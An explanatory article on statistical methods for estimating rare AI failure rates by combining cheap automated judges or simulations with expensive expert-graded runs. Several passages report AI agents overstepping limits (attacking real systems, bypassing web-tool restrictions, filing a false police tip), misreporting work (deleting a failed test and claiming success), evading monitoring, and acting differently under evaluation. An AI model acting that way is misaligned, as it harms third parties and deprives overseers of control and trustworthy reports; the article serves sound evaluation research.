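# Combining cheap and expensive evaluations to estimate rare failure rates of AI models

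## Why rare failures are expensive to count

Developers and outside evaluators often test an AI model on a few hundred or a few thousand cases before release. A model that does something harmful once in ten thousand uses will probably pass all of them, then fail every day once enough people use it. One way to estimate the rate of such rare failures, which comes largely from engineering, is to run many cheap tests that only approximate the behaviour of interest, and use a small number of expensive, trusted tests to work out how wrong the cheap ones are.

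Small failure rates matter because chatbots have so many conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The models labeled 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe "reality distortion potential", which includes cases where the chatbot confirms a user's delusion. A tester who read 500 of those conversations at random would have roughly two chances in three of finding no such case. But at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which the paper calls a conservative figure, would produce about 76,000 cases daily.

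### The terms, on one example

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its staff email, and an evaluator wants to know how often the agent sends a confidential file to an outsider without being asked to. A run is one task from start to finish, and its transcript is the written record of it. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a run drawn from a stated distribution of uses ends in this failure. Say p is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

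An estimator is a rule for estimating the failure rate p from test results. The simplest one is to run the agent n times and divide the number of failures by n. If p is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 runs will produce no failures 37% of the time, one failure 37% of the time, two failures 18% of the time, and three or more 8% of the time. So the reported rate may, by chance, be zero, correct, or at least double the true rate.

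Bias is the difference between an estimator's average result over many repetitions and the true value. Simple counting has no bias, provided that someone recognises every failure correctly. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard error. For simple counting the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Here the standard error is 0.0001, as large as the rate itself, so the estimate is nearly useless even though it is unbiased.

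Suppose an LLM judge, a language model that labels each transcript as harmful or harmless, replaces the careful human reader. If it flags 90% of true failures (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless runs (its false positive rate), it will raise about 101 flags in 10,000 runs, of which about one is real. An evaluator who counts every flag as a failure will report a rate of 0.0101, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.0001. More runs would reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

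Correlation describes how strongly two measurements rise and fall together from run to run, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation between this judge's labels and the truth is only 0.09, even though the judge could be described as 99% accurate. The correlation is low because nearly all of the judge's flags are false. If the false positive rate fell to one in 10,000, the correlation would rise to 0.65.

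Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that a cheap measurement can be biased and still correlate closely with the expensive one. For example, an agent in a mock email system might leak files ten times too often, but on the same kinds of task as in the expensive evaluation. An evaluator who knows the size of the bias can correct for it, but no correction can make up for a missing correlation.

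A confidence interval is a range computed from the data. If the evaluation were repeated many times, a stated share of these ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value.

### What counting costs

The useful measure of precision for a rare event is the relative standard error, r, which is the standard error divided by p. A standard error of 0.0001 would be excellent for a rate of one half and hopeless for a rate of 0.0001. The cost of reaching a given r follows from a general fact about averages of random runs (the plain Monte Carlo method), which Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, state in their review of the engineering literature: the mean squared error equals the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs. Put p(1 − p) for that variance, divide the standard error by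 p, and solve for n:

n = (1 − p)/(p r²) ≈ 1/(p r²) when p is small.

For p = 0.0001 and r = 0.25, this gives 160,000 runs. Since n times p is about 1/r², the evaluator needs about 16 failures for r = 0.25 whatever the failure rate, but a lower rate means it takes more runs to observe them. Halving r to 0.125 takes 64 failures, which requires 640,000 runs at the same p.

Even the 160,000 runs give a fairly rough estimate. If 16 failures turn up, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00006 to 0.00016, so the upper bound is nearly three times the lower. For a rate of 0.00001, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that around a million samples are needed. A million samples would yield ten failures on average and, by the formula above, a relative standard error of 0.32.

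A developer may be able to afford to generate a million short chatbot replies, but not to have people read a million transcripts carefully. If an expert needs ten minutes for each transcript of the email agent, reading 160,000 of them takes about 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work, for one version of one model.

### When no failure turns up

Evaluators who test a well-behaved model often see no failures. If the model's failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, includes the exact formula among its bounds for limited evidence. By that formula, 29 clean runs put the upper bound below 0.1, 299 put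 it below 0.01 and 2,995 put it below 0.001. A bound of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

This "rule of three" is commonly used in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them may still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, 57 times the email agent's rate.

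Bounding a rate takes 30,000 runs, compared with 160,000 for measuring it, but only if none of the 30,000 runs fails. The chance of that is 5% if the true rate is 0.0001, and 74% if it is ten times lower. So 30,000 runs are a sensible way to support a claim of "below one in ten thousand" only for a model that is a good deal safer than that. How much a clean result should reassure someone also depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand.

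All of these figures assume that runs are independent and drawn from the distribution of real use, and a fixed list of prompts meets neither condition very well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74% drew at least one. Those 3.13 million runs cover only 313 situations, and they don't show how the model behaves in the situations that real users bring.

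The 74% may also be too high, because an automatic judge supplied the labels. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once over 10,000 tries each. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its errors can't be that frequent for every model. The broad finding that one answer per prompt misses many failures probably still holds.

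### Three ways for a test to be cheap

Evaluators save money in three quite different places, and each saving brings its own error.

One way to make an evaluation cheaper is to keep the same transcript but replace the expert grader with an LLM judge or a simpler automatic check. The rate in the Claude study came from such labels. Sharma and colleagues compared them with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one severity level. This is reassuring about the judge in general, but less so about the count of severe cases, because a "moderate" case labeled "severe" would pass the check. An expert can later grade the same transcript, so any disagreement comes only from the graders.

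The environment, meaning everything the model interacts with during a run, can also be cheap or expensive. The cheapest are static probes, which consist of a fixed prompt and one reply, with no tools. Simulated tools cost more. When the email agent searches the mailbox, a program or a second language model makes up the search results. A realistic sandbox costs more again, because it is an isolated copy of a working system in which the agent's commands take effect. Comparing two environments is noisier than comparing two graders. Two graders can score the same transcript, but each environment produces a new one, and models answer with some randomness. An agent may leak the file in the simulation and behave well in the sandbox by chance, even if the two environments are equally likely to prompt a leak.

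Many evaluations save on both at once. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method used at OpenAI. The unreleased model is given the opening of a real conversation with an earlier model and writes the next reply, which another model then grades. The result can be wrong because the replayed setting differs from the real one or because the grader misjudges the reply. An expert who re-reads the transcripts will catch only the grader's mistakes.

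Human red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail, is expensive, like the environments, because a person's messages produce a new transcript each time. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluation programme that separates red-teaming from field testing. Its red-teaming probes adversarial or malicious use, while in field testing human users work with the system in realistic scenarios. The separation makes sense because a red team picks its inputs because they might work, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. If a red team succeeds in 3% of its attempts, then 3% estimates the failure rate among attackers of similar skill and persistence. It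 doesn't estimate the rate for company staff who want their email sorted, so red-teaming is the wrong standard for that rate, even though it is expensive.

The last way to reduce the expense is to test a stand-in, a version of the model altered to fail much more often. Angell and colleagues make theirs by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance with harmful requests, while Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights. A stand-in overstates the failure rate by design, so the evaluator corrects the estimate by comparing, for each transcript, the probability that the original model would have written it with the probability that the stand-in would. With this correction, Angell and colleagues estimate rates near 0.0001 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain an average of 0.05 failures. The correction needs no expert, but it does require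 the probabilities that both models assign to each word, which an outside evaluator often can't access. It also removes only the distortion introduced by the stand-in, so the result is still an estimate of how often the judge would flag the original model's transcripts as harmful in the environment tested.

### Cheap volume, expensive correction

Engineers met this problem in computer simulation, where resolving every eddy in a turbulent flow takes far more computation than calculating the flow's average over time. They call a simulation's closeness to the most trusted model its fidelity, and they developed "multilevel" and then "multi-fidelity" Monte Carlo methods to combine many runs of crude models with a few runs of the trusted one. According to Peherstorfer and colleagues, these methods all use the crude models for speed and keep using the trusted model to guarantee accuracy.

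Their survey deals with physical models, but it mentions that many of the methods could extend to other sources of information, such as expert opinion and experimental data. AI evaluation is one such extension. Cheap evaluations provide the large number of results needed to measure a rare failure. Expensive evaluations of some of the same cases show how far off the cheap results are, and the evaluator uses this to correct the average over the large cheap set. The simplest correction is to subtract the average disagreement.

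If the LLM judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate labels all 160,000 of the email agent's runs, it will flag about 1,600. An expert can read those in about 270 hours, compared with 27,000 hours for all the runs, and will find about 14 of the 16 real failures among them. The other one or two are among the more than 158,000 runs that the judge passed as harmless. An expert who searched those at random would read about 100,000 transcripts for each failure found.

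## Defining the rate and pairing the runs

Before experts read any transcripts, the evaluator has to decide which uses of the model count, what makes up one run, what counts as a failure, and which evaluation to trust as the standard. If any of these choices is bad, more testing can't fix it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

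### Which uses, and counted per what

The population is the set of uses over which the failure rate is averaged. In practice, it is limited to the uses the evaluator can get data on. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software and the coding product Codex. They also excluded every conversation with a file attachment, because their software couldn't handle attachments. They say their rates best describe this filtered set of conversations. For the email agent that leaks confidential files, excluding attachments would make the estimate nearly useless, because the remaining population would contain almost none of the tasks in which a file could leak.

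The unit of a failure rate is whatever the evaluator counts. Williams and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation, so their rates are per turn. The Claude study counted whole conversations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, counted sessions, and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and of evading monitoring in a similar share. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. A session can contain many turns, so 2% per session could be a far lower rate per turn.

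If each turn fails with probability q, independently of the others, a task of T turns contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

If turns fail independently with probability q = 0.001, a task with T = 20 turns has a 1 − (1 − q)^T = 2.0% chance of containing a failure. But failures tend to cluster, because some tasks can trigger a failure at every turn and most never do. Suppose every turn fails with probability 0.1 in 1% of tasks, and the other 99% never fail. The average rate per turn is still 0.001, but only 0.88% of tasks contain a failure. With 100 turns per task, the formula gives 9.5%, while the true figure is 1.0%.

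If turns do not fail independently, the turn rate q gives only a range for the task rate. When every task has T turns, the task rate lies between q and Tq, here between 0.1% and 2%. When tasks differ in length, a random sample of turns also over-represents long tasks, because a 40-turn conversation has forty times as many chances of being sampled as a one-turn conversation. An evaluator who cares about harm per task should therefore grade whole tasks, at least in a subsample, even though each one takes longer to read.

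### What counts as a failure, and by whose judgement

The definition of the email agent's failure doesn't settle every case that appears in the transcripts. The agent may attach the file and then delete the draft, send a link instead, or press send and have a mail filter stop the message. How the evaluator counts these cases changes the rate, and an evaluator who decides after seeing the results can push it in either direction. Williams and colleagues avoided this by fixing their automatic grader's instructions before they measured anything, and by describing their rates as outputs of that fixed procedure.

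The standard is the evaluation whose result the evaluator agrees to accept. Peherstorfer and colleagues define a high-fidelity model as one that is accurate enough for the task at hand, so it need not be perfectly accurate. Expert review of sandbox transcripts might be accurate enough to compare two versions of the email agent but not to promise customers a rate. The corrected estimate will inherit any error in the standard.

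### What human red-teamers can measure

The evaluator needs to know how common such attacks are to work out how much a red team's success rate adds to the deployment rate. If the red team with a 3% success rate is typical of real attackers, and one task in 100,000 is such an attack, then attacks contribute 0.0000003 to the email agent's failure rate of 0.0001, or 0.3% of it, and the red team's result doesn't measure the other 99.7%. Red-teamers also change tactics after a refusal and stop once something works, so their attempts aren't independent draws from any population.

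Results from OpenAI suggest that selected inputs don't reliably show even the direction of change. Williams and colleagues looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, and tested two ways of predicting whether the rate would rise or fall. Real prompts that had previously made models misbehave gave the right direction in 54% of cases, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations gave the right direction in 92%. This is indirect evidence about live red-teaming because the prompts were stored, but the selection problem is the same.

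Red-teamers can still help estimate the deployment rate by acting as expert graders. They know what a disguised failure looks like, so their labels on randomly drawn transcripts can serve as the trusted labels needed to correct a cheap judge. The transcripts must be drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities. If the red-teamers pick the ones that look suspicious, the labels no longer show how often the judge is wrong overall.

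They can also discover failure types that nobody had thought to count. Accidents reveal such failures too, but they can do harm in the process. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises that should have been offline. The company had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It then built one, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. That figure applies to a scenario designed to reproduce a known failure. Converting it to a deployment rate would require knowing how often such scenarios arise in real use, and Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to arise in ordinary use.

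Finally, a red team can estimate a rate per attack attempt, which is worth reporting separately. The evaluator has to define an attempt (how many messages, how much time, what access) and say who made it. Converting from attempts to campaigns has the same weakness as converting from turns to tasks. At 3% per attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time, but 50 variations on one bad idea may all fail together. Ten people making 50 attempts each also provide much less information than 500 attackers making one each.

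### Pairing the cheap and expensive runs

After settling on a rate, the evaluator connects the cheap and expensive evaluations through paired runs, which put the same scenario or transcript through both. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out the arithmetic for self-driving cars and four-legged robots, where real tests are slow and simulators are cheap.

Call the scenario X, the expensive result F and the cheap result G. For a failure rate, F and G are 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator has n scenarios with both results and k further scenarios with only the cheap one. The estimate is

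average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k cheap-only runs,

where β is a weight. The cheap result serves here as a control variate, a correlated quantity that absorbs some of the expensive result's random error. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. When cheap runs vastly outnumber expensive ones, the share of variance that pairing removes approaches ρ². A squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number of expensive runs needed for a given precision. A squared correlation of 0.01 saves about one expensive run in a hundred.

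This formula doesn't require the cheap test to measure the same event as the expensive one. Peherstorfer and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a low-fidelity model, but Luo and colleagues ask only for a useful correlation. So the number of times the email agent opens a confidential folder could serve as G, even though opening a folder isn't a leak.

The pairs needn't be exact. Luo and colleagues describe replaying the same recorded drive in a simulator, finding a similar drive in a database, or comparing a real result with the simulator's average over a category, such as urban driving at night. For the email agent, a category might be "requests from suppliers". Looser pairing is easier to arrange, but it discards information about what makes one request riskier than another in the same category.

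### How random outputs weaken the pairing

Even when the scenarios match exactly, the model's random choices differ between the mock mailbox and the sandbox. Let a(X) be the probability that scenario X ends in failure at the expensive level, and b(X) the same probability at the cheap level. Given the scenario, the two runs are separate draws, so both fail with probability a(X)b(X). Averaging over scenarios gives

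Cov(F, G) = E[a(X)b(X)] − E[a(X)] E[b(X)] = Cov(a(X), b(X)).

The covariance comes entirely from differences in risk between scenarios. The variance of each run also includes random variation within a scenario, which usually makes up most of the variance when failures are rare.

If an agent fails with probability 0.1 in the 1% of scenarios that are risky, independently at each level, and never fails in the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.001. The covariance between the two levels is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099, and the variance of a single run is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The correlation is therefore 0.099, and its square is about 0.01. In 100,000 scenarios, 1,000 would be risky, about 100 of those would fail in the sandbox, and about 10 of those would also fail in the mock mailbox. Pairing therefore saves only about 1% of the expensive runs, even though the cheap level has the same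 failure probability as the expensive one in every scenario.

Repeating the cheap run raises the squared correlation a little. The average of m cheap runs on one scenario has variance 0.000099 + 0.0009/m, so ten runs raise the squared correlation to about 0.05. Even with unlimited cheap runs it only reaches 0.000099/0.000999, just under 0.10, because the expensive run is still a single draw. Luo and colleagues raise the correlation in their experiments by training a function that predicts the expensive result from the cheap one and from features of the scenario. Such a function can correct for a poor simulator, but it can't raise the squared correlation above this limit, since no function of the scenario can predict the model's next random draw.

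Repeating the expensive run on the same scenario doesn't solve the problem. It raises the correlation between the two averages, but each repeat uses a run that could have tested a new scenario. Even if the evaluator knew each scenario's failure probability exactly, the remaining variance would be 0.0009 divided by the number of expensive runs, however those runs were spread across scenarios. Simple counting gives 0.000999 divided by the same number, so knowing the probabilities reduces the variance by less than 10%.

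The ceiling depends mostly on how reliably the risky scenarios produce a failure. The table varies only this reliability and keeps the overall failure rate at 0.001.

| Failure probability in the risky scenarios | ρ² with one cheap run | ρ² with ten cheap runs | ρ² with unlimited cheap runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

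It is hard to say which row describes current models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In one of the earlier incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs. Both cases came to light because something went wrong. Scenarios that fail often are more likely to be discovered this way, so typical risky scenarios may well belong nearer the top of the table.

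Two graders reading the same transcript avoid this loss because both see the same random choices. If an LLM judge catches 90% of the example agent's failures and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, the squared correlation between its labels and an expert's correct labels is 0.81, compared with 0.01 for single runs in two environments. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts instead, the squared correlation drops to 0.07.

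An evaluator can get part of this advantage across environments by starting both runs from the same half-finished transcript, much as Williams and colleagues do when they replay production conversations. If the transcript stops just before the email agent chooses a recipient, much of the random variation has already occurred, so both runs share it. The half-finished transcripts still have to come from the population of interest. If the evaluator picks only the alarming ones, the estimate has the same fault as a red team's success rate.

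### How realistic the standard can safely be

Testing an agent on live systems is the most realistic option, but its failures there do real damage. Estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 0.25 requires 16 failures, each of which would be an actual leak.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

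The best-known case happened on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site to say it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

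The case is also a good test of a failure definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The run might therefore be scored as clean if failure is defined as breaking an explicit instruction, but it would count as a failure if the definition is giving false information to a third party.

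Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The UK institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its usual practice for security tests but is no longer standard. Anthropic reports that the model's actions affected real people and organisations.

Sealing the sandbox protects outsiders but makes the standard less realistic, and it isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the measured failure rate. When Anthropic recreated one incident in simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in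 safety evaluations with comparable decisions in production, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. A wrong description of the purpose moved its success rate in the opposite direction from a correct one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a sandbox rate is an upper or lower bound on the real rate, and should report it as a sandbox rate.

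### A pilot-study checklist

A pilot study can expose most of these problems before the evaluator commits the main budget. The safety items below draw on the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

1. Write down the population with all its exclusions, and check that none of them removes the failure itself.
2. Choose the unit in which the harm occurs. If the cheap evaluation reports a rate per turn, grade some whole tasks to see how failures cluster.
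3. Have two experts apply the failure definition separately to the same transcripts, settle their disagreements, and then freeze it.
4. Draw scenarios at random. Keep the red team's scenarios in a separate file and report their rate separately.
5. Confirm that every task has a legitimate solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way outside the permitted scope.
6. Seal the sandbox, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and verify the settings before each evaluation. State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment.
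7. Run a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope. Decide beforehand whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure, and apply the same rule at both levels.
8. Take the random scenarios in which a cheap run failed, and run each one again. For rare failures, the share that fail a second time approximates the ceiling on ρ². If only three in 30 do, pairing single runs across environments will save very little. Repeat a few at the expensive level too, since its ceiling may differ.
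9. Record the full cost of a run at each level, including the expert's time.

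## Correcting a cheap grader with trusted labels

An LLM judge makes mistakes even when it reads the same transcripts as an expert. An evaluator can correct for these mistakes by having the expert label a random subset of the transcripts, and there are several formulas for computing the correction. For rare failures, the worst formula can require more than ten times as many expert labels as the best, and some give worse estimates than the expert labels alone.

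### The best weight for the judge's labels

Here the expensive result F is the expert's label for a transcript, and the cheap result G is the judge's. The expert labels n transcripts, and the judge labels those and k more. Rearranged, the control-variate estimate for paired runs is

average of F over the n + β × (average of G over the k − average of G over the n).

Both sets come from the same population, so the difference in brackets is zero on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any weight β that the evaluator fixes beforehand. If the expert's sample happens to contain unusually many flagged transcripts, it probably also contains unusually many failures, and the difference in brackets lowers the estimate to compensate.

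The variance of the estimate is

[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]/n + β² Var(G)/k.

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight,

β* = [Cov(F, G)/Var(G)] × k/(k + n),

and putting β* back gives the variance stated earlier for paired runs, of which a share 1 − ρ² remains when k is much larger than n. The number of expert labels shrinks by the same factor, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms for studies that must reach a given statistical power.

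*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with yes-or-no labels, Cov(F, G)/Var(G) is the share of flagged transcripts that are real failures minus the share of unflagged transcripts that are. If one flag in twelve is real and the judge misses almost no failures, each flag should count as about a twelfth of a failure.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) has the same form as the control-variate formula above. The original version sets β to 1, so the evaluator averages the judge's labels and subtracts the full average disagreement. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes the tuned version, often called PPI++, as a mixture of that estimate and the plain average of the expert's labels. This mixture is the same formula, with β as the weight on the original PPI estimate.

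In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) measured how much this saves in practice. Their method, Control Variates Evaluation, estimates how often people prefer one chatbot's reply to another's. They used 33,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two replies, and about 3,360 from the benchmark MT Bench. For every pair of chatbots with at least 100 human labels, they computed ρ² between the human choices and those of an automatic judge.

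On Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4 as the grader saved 12.2% of the human labels on average, and so did ArmoRM-8B, a much smaller model that scores replies. Another small model, Skywork-8B, saved 8.3%, which rose to 24.8% after Zhou and colleagues trained it further on human preferences about other chatbots. On MT Bench, the same training raised its saving from 7.5% to 12.6%. Zhou and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times for each setting and found that the error fell by almost exactly the amount that ρ² predicts. An evaluator can therefore use a small labeled pilot to forecast the saving before paying for the full evaluation.

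Even the largest of these savings corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5. But β is easier to estimate for preferences than for rare failures. When each chatbot wins a fair share of the comparisons, a hundred labels contain enough of both outcomes to estimate it.

### Why a judge that is 99% accurate hardly helps

Suppose an earlier version of the email agent leaks a file in one task in 1,000, so p is 0.001. Write s for the judge's sensitivity, f for its false positive rate and q for the share of all transcripts that it flags:

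q = ps + (1 − p)f.

Both labels are 1 in a share ps of the transcripts, so the covariance is ps − pq, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(s − f). The variances are p(1 − p) for the expert and q(1 − q) for the judge. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [q(1 − q)].

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the same formula.

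For the two judges compared earlier, which each catch 90% of the leaks, this again gives 0.07 for the noisy judge, which wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and 0.81 for the precise one, which wrongly flags one in 10,000. To reach a relative standard error of 0.25, an evaluator needs about 16,000 expert labels without a judge, about 14,800 with the noisy judge, and about 3,000 with the precise one.

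For rare failures, ρ² is approximately the judge's sensitivity times its precision, the share of its flags that are real. Only 8% of the noisy judge's flags are real, and 0.9 × 0.08 is about 0.07. The same approximation can take the form

ρ² ≈ s² / (s + f/p),

which depends on the false positive rate only through its ratio to the failure rate. When the two rates are equal and s is 0.9, ρ² is 0.43. If the developer then makes the agent ten times safer and the judge stays the same, ρ² drops to 0.07. A judge that worked well on last year's model may therefore be nearly useless on this year's, without having become any less accurate.

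A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how many expert labels it will save. The noisy judge labels 99.0% of transcripts correctly, but a program that marks every transcript as harmless would score 99.9% and have no correlation with the expert. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, a judge can agree with the truth that often, have no average bias, and still save no labels. Evaluators choosing a judge for rare failures should ask for its sensitivity and false positive rate on transcripts like their own.

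Reducing false flags also helps only up to a point. With no false flags, ρ² is roughly equal to the sensitivity, so a judge that misses half of the leaks can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most about half.

### Too few failures to tune the weight

The best weight depends on a covariance that the evaluator has to estimate from the paired transcripts. At a failure rate of 0.001, 500 random transcripts contain no failure 61% of the time. Every expert label is then 0, so the estimated covariance and the tuned weight are also 0, and the formula returns a failure rate and a standard error of 0. Another 30% of the time, the sample contains exactly one failure, and the weight depends almost entirely on whether the judge flagged it.

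*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in tests on generated code, where using the label budget on direct sampling found no failures for most targets.

Setting β to 1 doesn't help. The noisy judge flags about 1.09% of the large set. If it flags seven of the 500 paired transcripts and the expert finds all seven harmless, the estimated failure rate is 0.0109 − 0.0140, or about −0.003. If it flags three and all are harmless, the estimate is about 0.005, five times the true rate.

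Even when the outcome is more common, estimating the weight adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when that error outweighs the benefit. For data that follow a bell curve, tuned PPI beats n expert labels alone only if the judge's correlation with those labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). The noisy judge's correlation is 0.27, which would meet this threshold with 16 labels. But 16 random transcripts have only a 1.6% chance of containing a leak, so the threshold is not a useful guide for rare failures.

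An evaluator can fix the weight beforehand instead of estimating it, for example by using labels on an earlier version of the model. A rough value is good enough. The variance is a parabola in β with its lowest point at β*, so any fixed weight between zero and twice β* gives a lower variance than expert labels alone. The best weight for the noisy judge is about 0.08, so any positive weight below about 0.16 reduces the variance, whereas β = 1 multiplies it by ten.

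If none of the 500 expert labels is a failure, the estimate will still be close to zero with any sensible weight. Labeling flagged transcripts at a higher rate than the rest addresses the shortage of labeled failures more directly than adjusting the weight, because it changes which transcripts the expert reads.

### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

Another correction comes from medical screening. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to recover the true prevalence of a disease from the share of people who test positive, given the test's error rates. For an LLM judge, the flagged share is q = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

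p = (q − f)/(s − f).

With the noisy judge, q is 0.01089, so the formula gives 0.00089/0.89 = 0.001, the true failure rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. An evaluator who believes f is 0.009 instead of 0.010 will report a failure rate of 0.0021, about double the true rate, and one who believes it is 0.011 will report a negative rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the variance of this estimate when the evaluator has to learn s and f from expert labels, and the condition under which the method beats using the same labels directly. Under that condition, correcting a judge that is 90% accurate on both failures and harmless runs helps only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. At 99% accuracy on both, the correction helps at failure rates down to about 1%, and at 99.9%, down to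 about 0.1%. So for a good judge, the correction starts to help when the failure rate exceeds the judge's error rate.

The table applies the variance formulas to the email agent. It shows how many expert labels are needed for a relative standard error of 0.25 when p is 0.001, the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, and the judge can label unlimited transcripts.

| Method | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.0001 |
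|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| PPI with the best weight | 14,800 | 9,200 | 3,000 |
| PPI with β = 1 | 160,000 | 17,600 | 3,200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 202,000 | 21,500 | 3,800 |

All three corrections improve the estimate by nearly the same amount when the judge is precise, but when it is noisy, every correction except the tuned weight makes the estimate worse. The last column is a little optimistic because its figure for tuned PPI assumes the evaluator already knows a good weight. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would contain only about three failures, which is too few to estimate that weight reliably.

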